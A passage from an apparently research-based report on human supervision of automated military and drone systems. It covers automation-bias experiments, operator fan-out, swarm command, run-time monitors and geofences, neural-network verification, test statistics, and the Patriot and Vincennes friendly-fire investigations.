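When a person and an adviser disagree about a choice between two options, the person is more likely to be right only if the person's accuracy, p, is higher than the adviser's, q. A person who is right 72% of the time should ignore a random adviser, because the person still has a 72% chance of being right. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, that chance drops to 22%, and the person should switch. Holbrook and colleagues' participants did not know q. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Given that belief,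 switching was reasonable. The belief was wrong, but participants had little chance to find out because nobody told them the correct answers during the task.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. With advice from an algorithm, the estimated probability of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

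The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, hardly better than guessing. By the formula above, someone with that accuracy should follow almost any adviser that has learned the task.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

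The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice questions right, compared with 52% for the public, so they had more reason to stick to their own answers. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and the difference remained, but they can't separate the effect of military training from the selection of cadets or from the three years between the surveys. More encouragingly, the cadets took into account how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

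Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure appears to include trials where the algorithm confirmed a correct first answer, so the groups probably distrusted the algorithm less than the figure suggests.

People may be more sceptical of a machine's moral advice. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants received advice on ethical military decisions from a robot or a human. Many questioned the robot's moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the advice blindly, but people seldom describe themselves that way. Holbrook and colleagues instead measured what participants did.

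Accurate machines may make the bias worse. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one system makes ten errors per 100 decisions and its supervisor catches half of them. A better system makes only one error per 100 decisions, but its supervisor trusts it more and catches only a tenth of its errors. The better system still lets fewer errors through, 0.9 per 100 decisions instead of 5, but its supervisor prevents only 0.1 instead of 5, which raises the question of whether that supervisor is worth having.

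### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise effectively. The usual formula depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to restore acceptable performance.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

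If a drone can be left alone for 60 s and then needs 15 s of attention, the fan-out (the number of drones one operator can handle) is five. If the requests are evenly spaced, the operator attends to the first drone at 0 s, the second at 15 s and the fifth at 60 s, and finishes at 75 s, just as the first needs attention again. The operator has to work without a break to keep any drone from waiting.

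Now suppose that a gust of wind makes all five ask for help at once. The first gets it immediately and the fifth waits 60 s. The average wait is 30 s. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The result drops from 5 to 2.3 if the drones' requests keep arriving at the same time, as they might in bad weather or under attack. If nothing else disturbed them, the requests would be evenly spaced again after the first round, because the operator helped the drones one after another.

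Most requests would be neither perfectly spaced nor simultaneous. If neglect and interaction times vary randomly (exponentially) around the same averages, queueing theory gives these results:

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 s |
| 4 | 69% | 12 s |
| 5 | 80% | 19 s |

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard this operator should have four drones, although the simple formula allows five.

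A queue is also a lesser problem than a drone whose operator doesn't know it needs attention. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators often failed to notice that a drone needed them. Some left one circling after forgetting to fire, or let one fly into a danger zone. These lapses accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Including every kind of waiting lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest for the group with the veto, whose software did the most.

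Fan-out is an average, so it can mislead when decisions have deadlines. A 12 s wait does no harm to a drone circling a field, but the drone in the earlier example reaches its object in 6 s. A veto works only if each machine separately meets the veto-window condition.

### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for a series of field exercises in which one person commanded a large robot swarm in a mock town. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!", based on the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days the commander had 81 to 93 real drones and ground robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

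Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 estimates, 3.2% exceeded the overload threshold, which amounts to about half an hour out of 17 hours. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams explains that periods of high workload typically lasted three to five minutes and occurred, for example, when strong winds caused trouble with the drones.

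The commander could not have attended to each robot separately. By the fan-out formula, a commander who gave each of 100 robots 30 seconds of attention would have to leave each one alone for about 50 minutes, but the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and chose from a menu of prepared tactics, such as surveying a building, which software assigned to suitable vehicles. Drones with low batteries automatically arranged replacements. Preparing a tactic briefly raised the commander's workload, but starting a prepared mission plan hardly changed it.

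The study is good evidence that one person can direct a swarm, but much weaker evidence that one person can check a swarm's decisions. Printed tags stood in for fighters, civilians and bombs, and the robots looked up what each tag meant, so nobody had to judge whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle. The study measured whether the commanders were overloaded, and an operator can have a manageable workload without ever checking the software's identifications.

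The description "one person" also needs some qualification, because other team members watched for safety and changed batteries, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same programme that divided the human work into five roles, including a commander who followed the situation and a separate operator who gave the swarm its tactics. Adams and colleagues had only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system since 2017. Their workload figures are also uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual workload figures came from a model of another task, and the noise meter kept failing.

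### What helps supervisors

Alerting operators to one problem can draw their attention away from others. Cummings and Mitchell's third group had an aid that highlighted coming bottlenecks and suggested how to avoid them. The operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. In the busier session, their drones waited longer in queues than those of the veto group, and more problems went unnoticed. Designers therefore have to test what operators stop looking at as well as what they notice.

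Explanations of a system's output have had mixed results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs made people think critically about the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. This is a reason to show a supervisor the original image or a second sensor's reading rather than a sentence justifying the software's output.

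Another approach is to make people think before they rely on the software. A system might require a period of deliberation before it reveals its recommendation, or reveal it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying this for lethal decisions, citing an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such interventions reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. But in Holbrook and colleagues' own experiments, participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still gave way when it disagreed, so committing to an answer first is not enough protection on its own. The method suits mission planning but is too slow for a last-second veto, because a drone at 25 m/s flies 125 m during a five-second pause.

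Training probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. The West Point cadets learn about AI and military decisions, and they followed wrong advice less often, but they weren't randomly assigned to that training. Olson and Sarter's airline pilots had extensive training of another kind and still approved actions they should have refused. A better test would be to train half of a group to recognise a particular system's typical errors and then compare the two halves on that system. The cadets adjusted their trust when they heard how well tested the adviser was, which suggests including test records in supervisors' training.

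Supervisors could also receive planted test cases, as airport screeners do when software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. None of the experiments described here tried this, but there are two reasons to expect it to work. It would make the machine seem less than perfectly accurate, which should reduce automation bias, according to Lyell and Coiera's review. It would also make it possible to measure how often a supervisor catches errors, which ordinary operation can't do because real errors are too rare. If software errs once in 1,000 decisions and a supervisor reviews 200 a day, a real error turns up only every five days on average. Ten planted errors a day would give 200 results in 20 days, enough to estimate a detection rate of 80% to within about six percentage points. The planted cases must never be able to trigger a real action, and they take some of the supervisor's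 time.

### Students and simulators

Real crews know their equipment better than the university students and online volunteers in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, who had not worked with the robot before and never learned whether its advice was right. Experience might therefore protect crews from a system that gave random advice, because they would soon notice, but it would protect them less from one that had been right for months.

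The tasks also contain far more errors than a usable machine would make. Half of the advice in the aircraft surveys was wrong, and every descent in Olson and Sarter's simulator contained a conflict. A supervisor on quiet night shifts might see nothing wrong for weeks. Cummings and Mitchell's simulation ran several times faster than real time to fit a strike lasting hours into 30 minutes. This made the experiment practical but removed most of the boredom, which they name as one cause of lost awareness.

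*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. An engineer who needs to know whether a supervisor can respond in four seconds should therefore measure response times with the actual crew, screen and shift length, and look at the slowest responses as well as the mean.

The results are more useful for identifying mistakes that people can make than for predicting how often a crew will make them. Thirty professional pilots who miss conflicts are enough to show that a consent button doesn't guarantee informed consent, but not to establish how often a drone crew would miss one. Crews also work under orders, so a cadet who questions an algorithm in a 12-minute survey might not do so after a commander has ordered the unit to accept every identification above a certain score. Kahn and colleagues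 point out that if standard procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, and they suggest studying this with teams.

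## Proofs and tests of limits built into the machine

People can set limits before launch and have the machine enforce them at its own speed, rather than rely on supervisors to catch its errors. The dispute described earlier is about whether this counts as meaningful control. Engineers can check whether the limits hold, partly by proof and partly by testing.

### Limits people can set before launch

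Suppose an operator sends a drone to attach sensors to a power line. The operator allows it to fly within 200 m of the line for 20 minutes, touch only pylons, and attach at most three sensors.

| Limit | What the software compares | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Position with a map | The position signal is wrong or missing |
| Duration | A clock with an end time | A restart resets the clock |
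| Number of actions | A counter with a maximum | Ten drones each have their own counter |
| Object type | A camera image with what a detector has learned | The detector mistakes something else for a pylon |

Area, duration and number take simple arithmetic. Object type takes a trained detector, with all the errors described earlier.

One limit can partly compensate when another fails. In still air, a drone with a top speed of 20 m/s can get at most 6 km from its launch site in five minutes, so a five-minute time limit still roughly confines it if the position signal fails. A limit on the number of actions also reduces the harm from faults that nobody foresaw. If a drone limited to three attachments mistakes trees for pylons, it can attach sensors to at most three trees, though ten such drones can attach them to thirty.

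Some limits apply to a whole journey. A manoeuvre that avoids every obstacle can still leave a car unable to finish its route, so *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes checking whether each high-level command still lets the car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. Similarly, a drone with nine minutes of battery left that needs seven to fly home would have to skip a three-minute detour, even if there were no obstacles.

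The software also needs a prepared response for when the machine reaches a limit. *DesCert* (2022) specifies one for a drone that wind has carried too close to or past its geofence, the boundary it must not cross. The drone has five seconds to get back inside a safety margin. If it succeeds, it continues the mission. Otherwise it lands, reports its location and ends the mission.

Designers can use similar responses for a lost radio link, but none is safe everywhere. A drone that flies home may cross a road, one that lands may hit somebody, and one that shuts off its motors falls. Self-deactivation goes further by permanently removing the machine's ability to act. It is most dependable when it doesn't rely on software. A device that needs battery power to act becomes inert when the battery runs out, even if its clock has failed, so a lost one doesn't stay dangerous for years.

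### A simple program that checks a complex one

Run-time monitors, the simple checking programs mentioned earlier, usually follow the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. It has a complex controller, a monitor and a simple fallback controller, and it repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller, often a neural network, computes a command.
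2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the machine by the next check.
3. The monitor calculates whether the fallback could still keep the machine within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the command goes to the motors. If not, the monitor disconnects the complex controller and the fallback takes over.
5. Once the machine is well within its limits again, the monitor reconnects the complex controller.

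Step 3 is easy to get wrong because the monitor has to check whether the drone can still recover, not just whether it has already broken a limit. If a drone is 1 m inside its boundary and flying toward it at 20 m/s, no controller can keep it inside.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback only needs a simple, verified way to keep or restore safety. On a drone, it might only brake and hover. Engineers can then prove that the drone respects the limit without proving anything about the neural network that normally controls it, as long as the monitor, the fallback and their assumptions about the drone's physics are right.

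### Braking before a geofence

Suppose a drone flies straight towards a geofence. The monitor checks its position every 0.1 s. The drone needs 0.3 s to tilt back before it can brake, then brakes at 5 m/s². Its position signal may be wrong by 3 m. The table shows how far from the boundary the drone has to respond, calculated with the stopping-distance formula given earlier.

| | 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 30 m/s |
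|---|---|---|---|
| Distance until the next check | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m |
| Distance while tilting | 3 m | 6 m | 9 m |
| Braking distance | 10 m | 40 m | 90 m |
| Position error | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| Total | 17 m | 51 m | 105 m |

At 20 m/s, the fallback needs 49 m to stop the drone, which travels 2 m between checks. If the drone is 52 m from the boundary, it will still have 50 m at the next check, so the monitor lets it continue. At 50 m, waiting for the next check would leave only 48 m, so the monitor switches to the fallback and the drone stops with at least 1 m to spare. If a supervisor had to order the braking, the 3.25 s assumed earlier for judgement and the radio link would add 65 m to the stopping distance.

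Wind can make this calculation wrong. A tailwind of 5 m/s raises the drone's speed over the ground from 20 to 25 m/s and the total from 51 m to about 76 m, even if the drone can still brake just as hard.

*Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) reports flight tests of a geofence that uses a control barrier function, a formula that defines which combinations of position and speed are safe. The software changes the pilot's commands when they would lead to an unsafe combination. In one test, the pilot flew at 104 km/h towards a virtual barrier and tried to push through it. The drone began to brake 15 m from the barrier and got no closer than 1.7 m.

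The drone had to brake at about three times the acceleration of gravity to stop in that distance. A drone that brakes at only 5 m/s² would have crossed the barrier at about 94 km/h. A geofence therefore has to be designed for the particular drone, including its payload, and a successful test on a racing drone is little evidence that the geofence would stop a delivery drone.

In another test, the pilot stopped sending commands when the drone was 70 m above the ground, as if the radio link had failed. The drone fell at up to 60 km/h before the software slowed it to a stop 1.8 m above the ground.

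Some systems keep the geofence separate from the autopilot, so that one fault can't disable both. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes an independent on-board safety net that NASA built for this purpose. If such a system can only cut power to the motors, it needs a wider margin than one that can brake. Ignoring air resistance, a drone flying at 20 m/s at a height of 60 m would travel about 70 m forwards during its 3.5 s fall.

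Another NASA presentation, *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS* (Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues), calls the task "conceptually simple": load the limits, navigate, identify impending violations and act to avoid them. Each step depends on knowing the drone's position. The monitor in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) checks whether a line between the aircraft's last two positions crosses the fence. This catches an aircraft that cuts a corner between two readings, but the monitor can detect a crossing only after it has happened. The monitor also raises an alarm if the position data are too old or the measured speed suddenly jumps. A false signal that changes smoothly might still pass those checks.

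### Monitors for learned controllers

A neural network can give a wrong answer or give a right one too late. Graphics processors run neural networks quickly on average but don't guarantee how long any single image will take. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, dealt with both problems on one chip. They ran the neural network under Linux in one isolated part of the system, and the monitor, fallback, sensors and motor controls in another. The monitor can still switch to the fallback if the network's output is late or an attacker takes over the network's part of the system.

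They tested the design on a rod that a motor has to balance upright and on a small wheeled rover. For the rod, they could calculate the set of positions and speeds from which the fallback would recover. The rover's surroundings were too varied for such a calculation, so they set limits, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. The fallback prevented faults by the learned controller in both cases, but the guarantee is stronger for the rod because it comes from a calculation instead of the designers' judgement of what might go wrong.

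Nesti and colleagues also warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can make a machine unstable. Designers can reduce this risk by reconnecting the network only when the machine is well inside the limit, as in step 5.

Another approach is to train a second neural network to produce a safety certificate, a function that proves the machine will stay safe if the function meets certain conditions. Checking those conditions for every possible situation can take too much computing. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes checking them while the machine operates. This takes less computing, but a check can fail when the machine is already moving, so the machine still needs a fallback.

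NASA has flown run-time monitors on small drones. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests for urban operations in which the safety software ran independently of an uncertified autopilot. The safety software could start an emergency manoeuvre automatically or leave it to the pilot.

### Proving what a neural network will do

Monitors let engineers use a complex controller without trusting it. In formal verification, engineers try to prove a property of the controller itself for every input in a given range, not only for the inputs tested.

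The standard example is ACAS Xu, which advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original version looked up its advice in a large table, and a prototype replaced the table with neural networks that approximated it. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) reproduces a comparison in which the network's advice has unsafe regions that the table's does not.

*Reluplex* (2017) presents a program that checks neural networks built from units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero if it isn't, so it is always in one of two states, and in each state it follows a linear formula.

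Suppose a tiny network takes an input x between 0 and 10, computes h = max(0, x − 4) with a single ReLU, and outputs y = 2h + 1. Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 14. If x is at most 4, then h is 0 and y is 1. If x is greater than 4, then y = 2x − 7, which is at most 13. These two cases cover every possible input, which no number of tests could do. If the limit were 12, the same calculation would produce a counterexample, x = 10.

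A network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex lets some ReLUs break their rule temporarily while it searches for a counterexample, then corrects them step by step. It divides the problem into cases only when it has to. In 2017 it could handle networks ten times as large as earlier methods could.

The networks were still small. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the smallest vision-language models described earlier have 256 million. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are widely used to recognise images.

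Even a fast enough verifier would need a precise statement to prove. Engineers can write one for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. They might require that the system never advise a right turn when another aircraft is close on the right. Nobody can write down which pixel values amount to a civilian. Engineers can prove that a detector's label stays the same when every pixel changes slightly, but the label may have been wrong to begin with. The ACAS Xu proofs also assume correct inputs. If a sensor reports the wrong position for the other aircraft, the network can meet the proven requirement and still give the wrong advice for the aircraft's real position.

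### The F-16 ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters has operated in real emergencies. It resembles a Simplex design in which the pilot is the complex controller. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict a collision with the ground. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the acceleration of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to act but can override the system.

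Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the US Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports a similar rescue of a trainee from an allied country. These cases are convincing because an unconscious pilot could hardly have pulled up in time. When the pilot was merely distracted, it is harder to know what would have happened without the system.

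Edwards Air Force Base counts 34 F-16 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, or two to three a year, with 24 deaths. Twelve saves in twelve years is a lower rate, but the fleet has changed and not every F-16 had the system. The count of saves may also be out of date. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), Lockheed Martin's Israeli head gave the same numbers, with the words "at least", when announcing that Israel's F-16s would receive the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 deaths, but the laboratory helped to build it. A full assessment would also need the number of crashes the system failed to prevent and the number of times it pulled up for no reason.

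Pilots might switch off a system that kept interrupting them needlessly, so Air Combat Command requires this one to activate only when it has to. It can wait until the last moment because it needs only a few measurable quantities to calculate a pull-up. A system that had to judge whether a pilot was attacking the right building could not rely on such a calculation.

Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012) reports that NASA also ran a version on a smartphone linked to a small drone's autopilot in 2012, and that the software repeatedly turned the drone away from mountains. The US Navy plans to install the full system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

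### What a monitor cannot measure

A satellite receiver can measure a drone's position to within a few metres, and the monitor can then check that position against a limit using exact arithmetic. To check whether a civilian is present, the monitor needs a camera and a detector, because no instrument measures this directly. If the monitor uses the same detector as the complex controller, both will miss the same people.

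A second detector helps less when both detectors tend to fail in the same conditions. Suppose each detector misses 5% of people. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person in 0.25% of cases. But suppose instead that a tenth of cases occur in the dark, where each detector independently misses half of the people, and that neither misses anyone in daylight. Each still misses 5% overall, but both miss the same person in 2.5% of cases, ten times as often.

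*GURU* describes the same problem in nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use systems with different designs. A camera and a heat sensor should therefore work better than two cameras, but on a hot day the heat sensor may miss people too.

*Safe2Ditch Autonomous Crash Management System for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Glaab, Glaab and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of a system that sends a failing drone to a prepared landing site and uses a camera to check that the site is clear. The prototype detects only movement, so it would miss someone standing still. During seven of 13 test flights, a radio-controlled truck carried a person-sized foam board in and around the site.

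The software detected the truck within one or two seconds. The drone had an exact description of the landing site, a circle 18 m across, but to tell whether the truck was inside it, the software also had to place the truck on the same map. In flights that started from 60 m, the drone diverted to another site an average of 11 s after the truck came into view. In flights that started from 120 m, the average was 40 s, though one unusual flight may have inflated that figure. At its descent speed, the prototype drops 60 m in 40 s. Glaab and colleagues suspected an error in converting the camera's view into positions on the ground.

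People can narrow this gap by replacing a judgement with something measurable. For example, the limit "no civilian is present" might become "inside the fenced test range, within an hour of the last search". The monitor can check both conditions exactly. People then have to make sure the fence is intact, the search was thorough, and nobody has come in since.

An unreliable detector is also safer when used to stop a machine than when used to permit it to act. If the drone may act only inside the searched range and the detector can only stop it, a person the detector misses is in no more danger than they would be without it, and a false alarm wastes one flight. This doesn't work where stopping is itself dangerous, as it could be for the interceptor that protects a base.

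### What failure-free tests establish

Where proof is impossible, engineers have to count failures. Suppose a machine fails with probability p in each trial. The probability that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, n has to be large enough to make that probability at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small p, the answer is roughly 3/p.

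| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5,000 hours |

Showing with 95% confidence that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, because a machine that failed at that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4,700. Glaab and colleagues' system raised no false alarms in its six flights without the truck, but at the same confidence level its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

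A failure rate below 1 in 1,000 may still be far too high. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that an error rate of 0.1% could be acceptable in a recommendation algorithm but catastrophic in flight control. If 0.1% of flights failed, a thousand drones each making ten flights a day would have ten failures a day.

The result also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If 30 of the 3,000 flights took place at night and none of them failed, the night-time failure rate could still be about 9.5%. Trials that repeat the same route in the same weather aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would. An enemy will look for conditions that nobody tested. Simulations can cover more situations, but their results are only as reliable as the simulator is accurate. Each software update may also change the failure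 rate. Butler and colleagues consider traditional testing infeasible for millions of drones whose AI models keep changing.

A run-time monitor can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the complex controller makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights, and the monitor and fallback fail to correct fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those errors. The drone then breaks its limit in fewer than one flight in a million. Testing the whole drone for that rate would take about three million flights, while testing the two parts separately takes about 3,000 trials each, though with slightly less confidence in the combined result. The monitor's trials have to use errors like those the controller really makes. Engineers can produce such errors for a geofence by commanding the drone to fly toward the boundary, but to produce them for missed civilians, they would first have to know which people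 the detector misses.

### Logs, audits and staged release

Tests won't find every fault, so people also need ways to find faults during use. A log of the monitor's interventions can reveal a fault before it causes an accident. If the fallback has stopped drones near the same bridge 12 times in 1,000 flights, the complex controller probably has a problem with that bridge, even though no drone has hit it. Moore, Balachandran and colleagues recorded data from more than 100 NASA drone flights, some with emergency manoeuvres, so engineers can also study how the fallbacks behaved.

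Engineers can replay recordings of past flights through new software to see whether it would have chosen differently. This works well for a single decision. But if the new software would have turned left where the old software turned right, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and engineers would need a simulator or a new flight to see what happens next.

Reviewers can't examine every recorded decision, but they can check a random sample. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision if 1% of decisions are wrong, and a 26% chance if 0.1% are. Adding decisions that had low confidence scores or in which a monitor intervened would probably turn up more errors, but the random sample is still necessary because wrong answers can also have high confidence scores. Reviewers have minutes for each case instead of seconds. They should judge the image before they see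 the software's answer, although the experiments on automation bias suggest that this protects them only partly.

Staged release limits the damage while people learn how a system fails. Suppose an undiscovered fault causes one failure in 500 flights and each drone flies ten times a day. A fleet of 1,000 drones would have about 20 failures on the first day, while a trial group of ten would have about one every five days. Butler and colleagues propose that regulators approve particular uses in particular settings and revise the list as evidence accumulates. A drone might start over empty fields, then move to roads and later towns, with a way to return to the previous software if failures increase.

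These methods can improve only the decisions a system has yet to make. They suit deliveries over farmland, where an early failure usually means a broken drone and a lost parcel. They suit weapons much less, because the first error found in a log may already have killed someone.

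## Investigations of accidents with fast automatic systems

Armies and navies have used fast automatic weapons for decades, and a few of these weapons have killed the wrong people. Official investigators then reconstruct who knew what and when, sometimes to the second. Their reports deal with trained crews and real missiles, unlike the experiments on supervisors. Stock exchanges and driverless cars are a useful comparison because people can usually stop them at much less risk than stopping a weapon.

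### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on air defence for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage ballistic missiles too quickly for people to take part in each step.

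Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the radio signal that prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves, but received no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

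The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's crew had followed their rules of engagement. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

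According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the figure as less than ten seconds. The two may count from different moments, but the difference matters because the crew could have asked somebody a question in a minute but hardly in ten seconds. The inquiry also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which would have been the right approach against a real missile.

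After this accident, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. In early April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare to fire, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Hawley's later account, its seeker had searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and found the aircraft instead.

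The standby rule created a pause, but the same order ended the pause and released the missile, so anyone who forgot which mode the batteries were in could fire by accident. A safer arrangement would have required a separate order to fire.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could still have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. An Army briefing quoted in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) supports that view. Officers had trained mainly to counter ballistic missiles for 12 years, and their skill at keeping track of aircraft had declined. The general who later asked Hawley for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

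The Air Force responded by barring the batteries from firing, even in self-defence. The batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily Iraq launched no more at them. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called for better identification equipment, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more control by operators. The Army added training on similar incidents and more checks on decisions to fire. Yet when the Army tested new software meant to correct the problems, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often, and Hawley saw many of the same human errors.

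Hawley doubts that more supervision is enough. People are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and a badly trained crew adds so little that the system is in effect fully automatic. Hawley would still use the automatic mode against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. But that mode was poorly suited to the 2003 campaign, when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

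### Correct data on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets at once and can guide missiles to them. The system's data were correct, and people decided to fire.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the timing from the ship's recordings.

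| Time before the decision to fire | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 min 5 s | The ship detected the aircraft after take-off |
| About 4 min | The captain learned of a possible threat |
| Less than 1 min | The aircraft came within about ten miles, and the captain had to choose |
| 20 to 30 s | An operator began to report that it was descending |

The aircraft was climbing, as the consoles of both the operator and the captain's air defence adviser showed. The adviser passed on the false report without checking the console. The captain relied on the adviser's word, partly because the ship was in a gunfight with small Iranian boats, and partly because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed.

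Earlier, the crew had received one identification signal of a type that Iranian F-14 fighters used, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground at the same airport. An operator mistakenly called out "F-14", and from then on the air-defence team assumed the aircraft was one. Navy doctors suggested that the operator who reported a descent may have interpreted the numbers to fit what the team already believed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes the chief investigator, Rear Admiral Fogarty, who blamed stress and "unconscious distortion of data".

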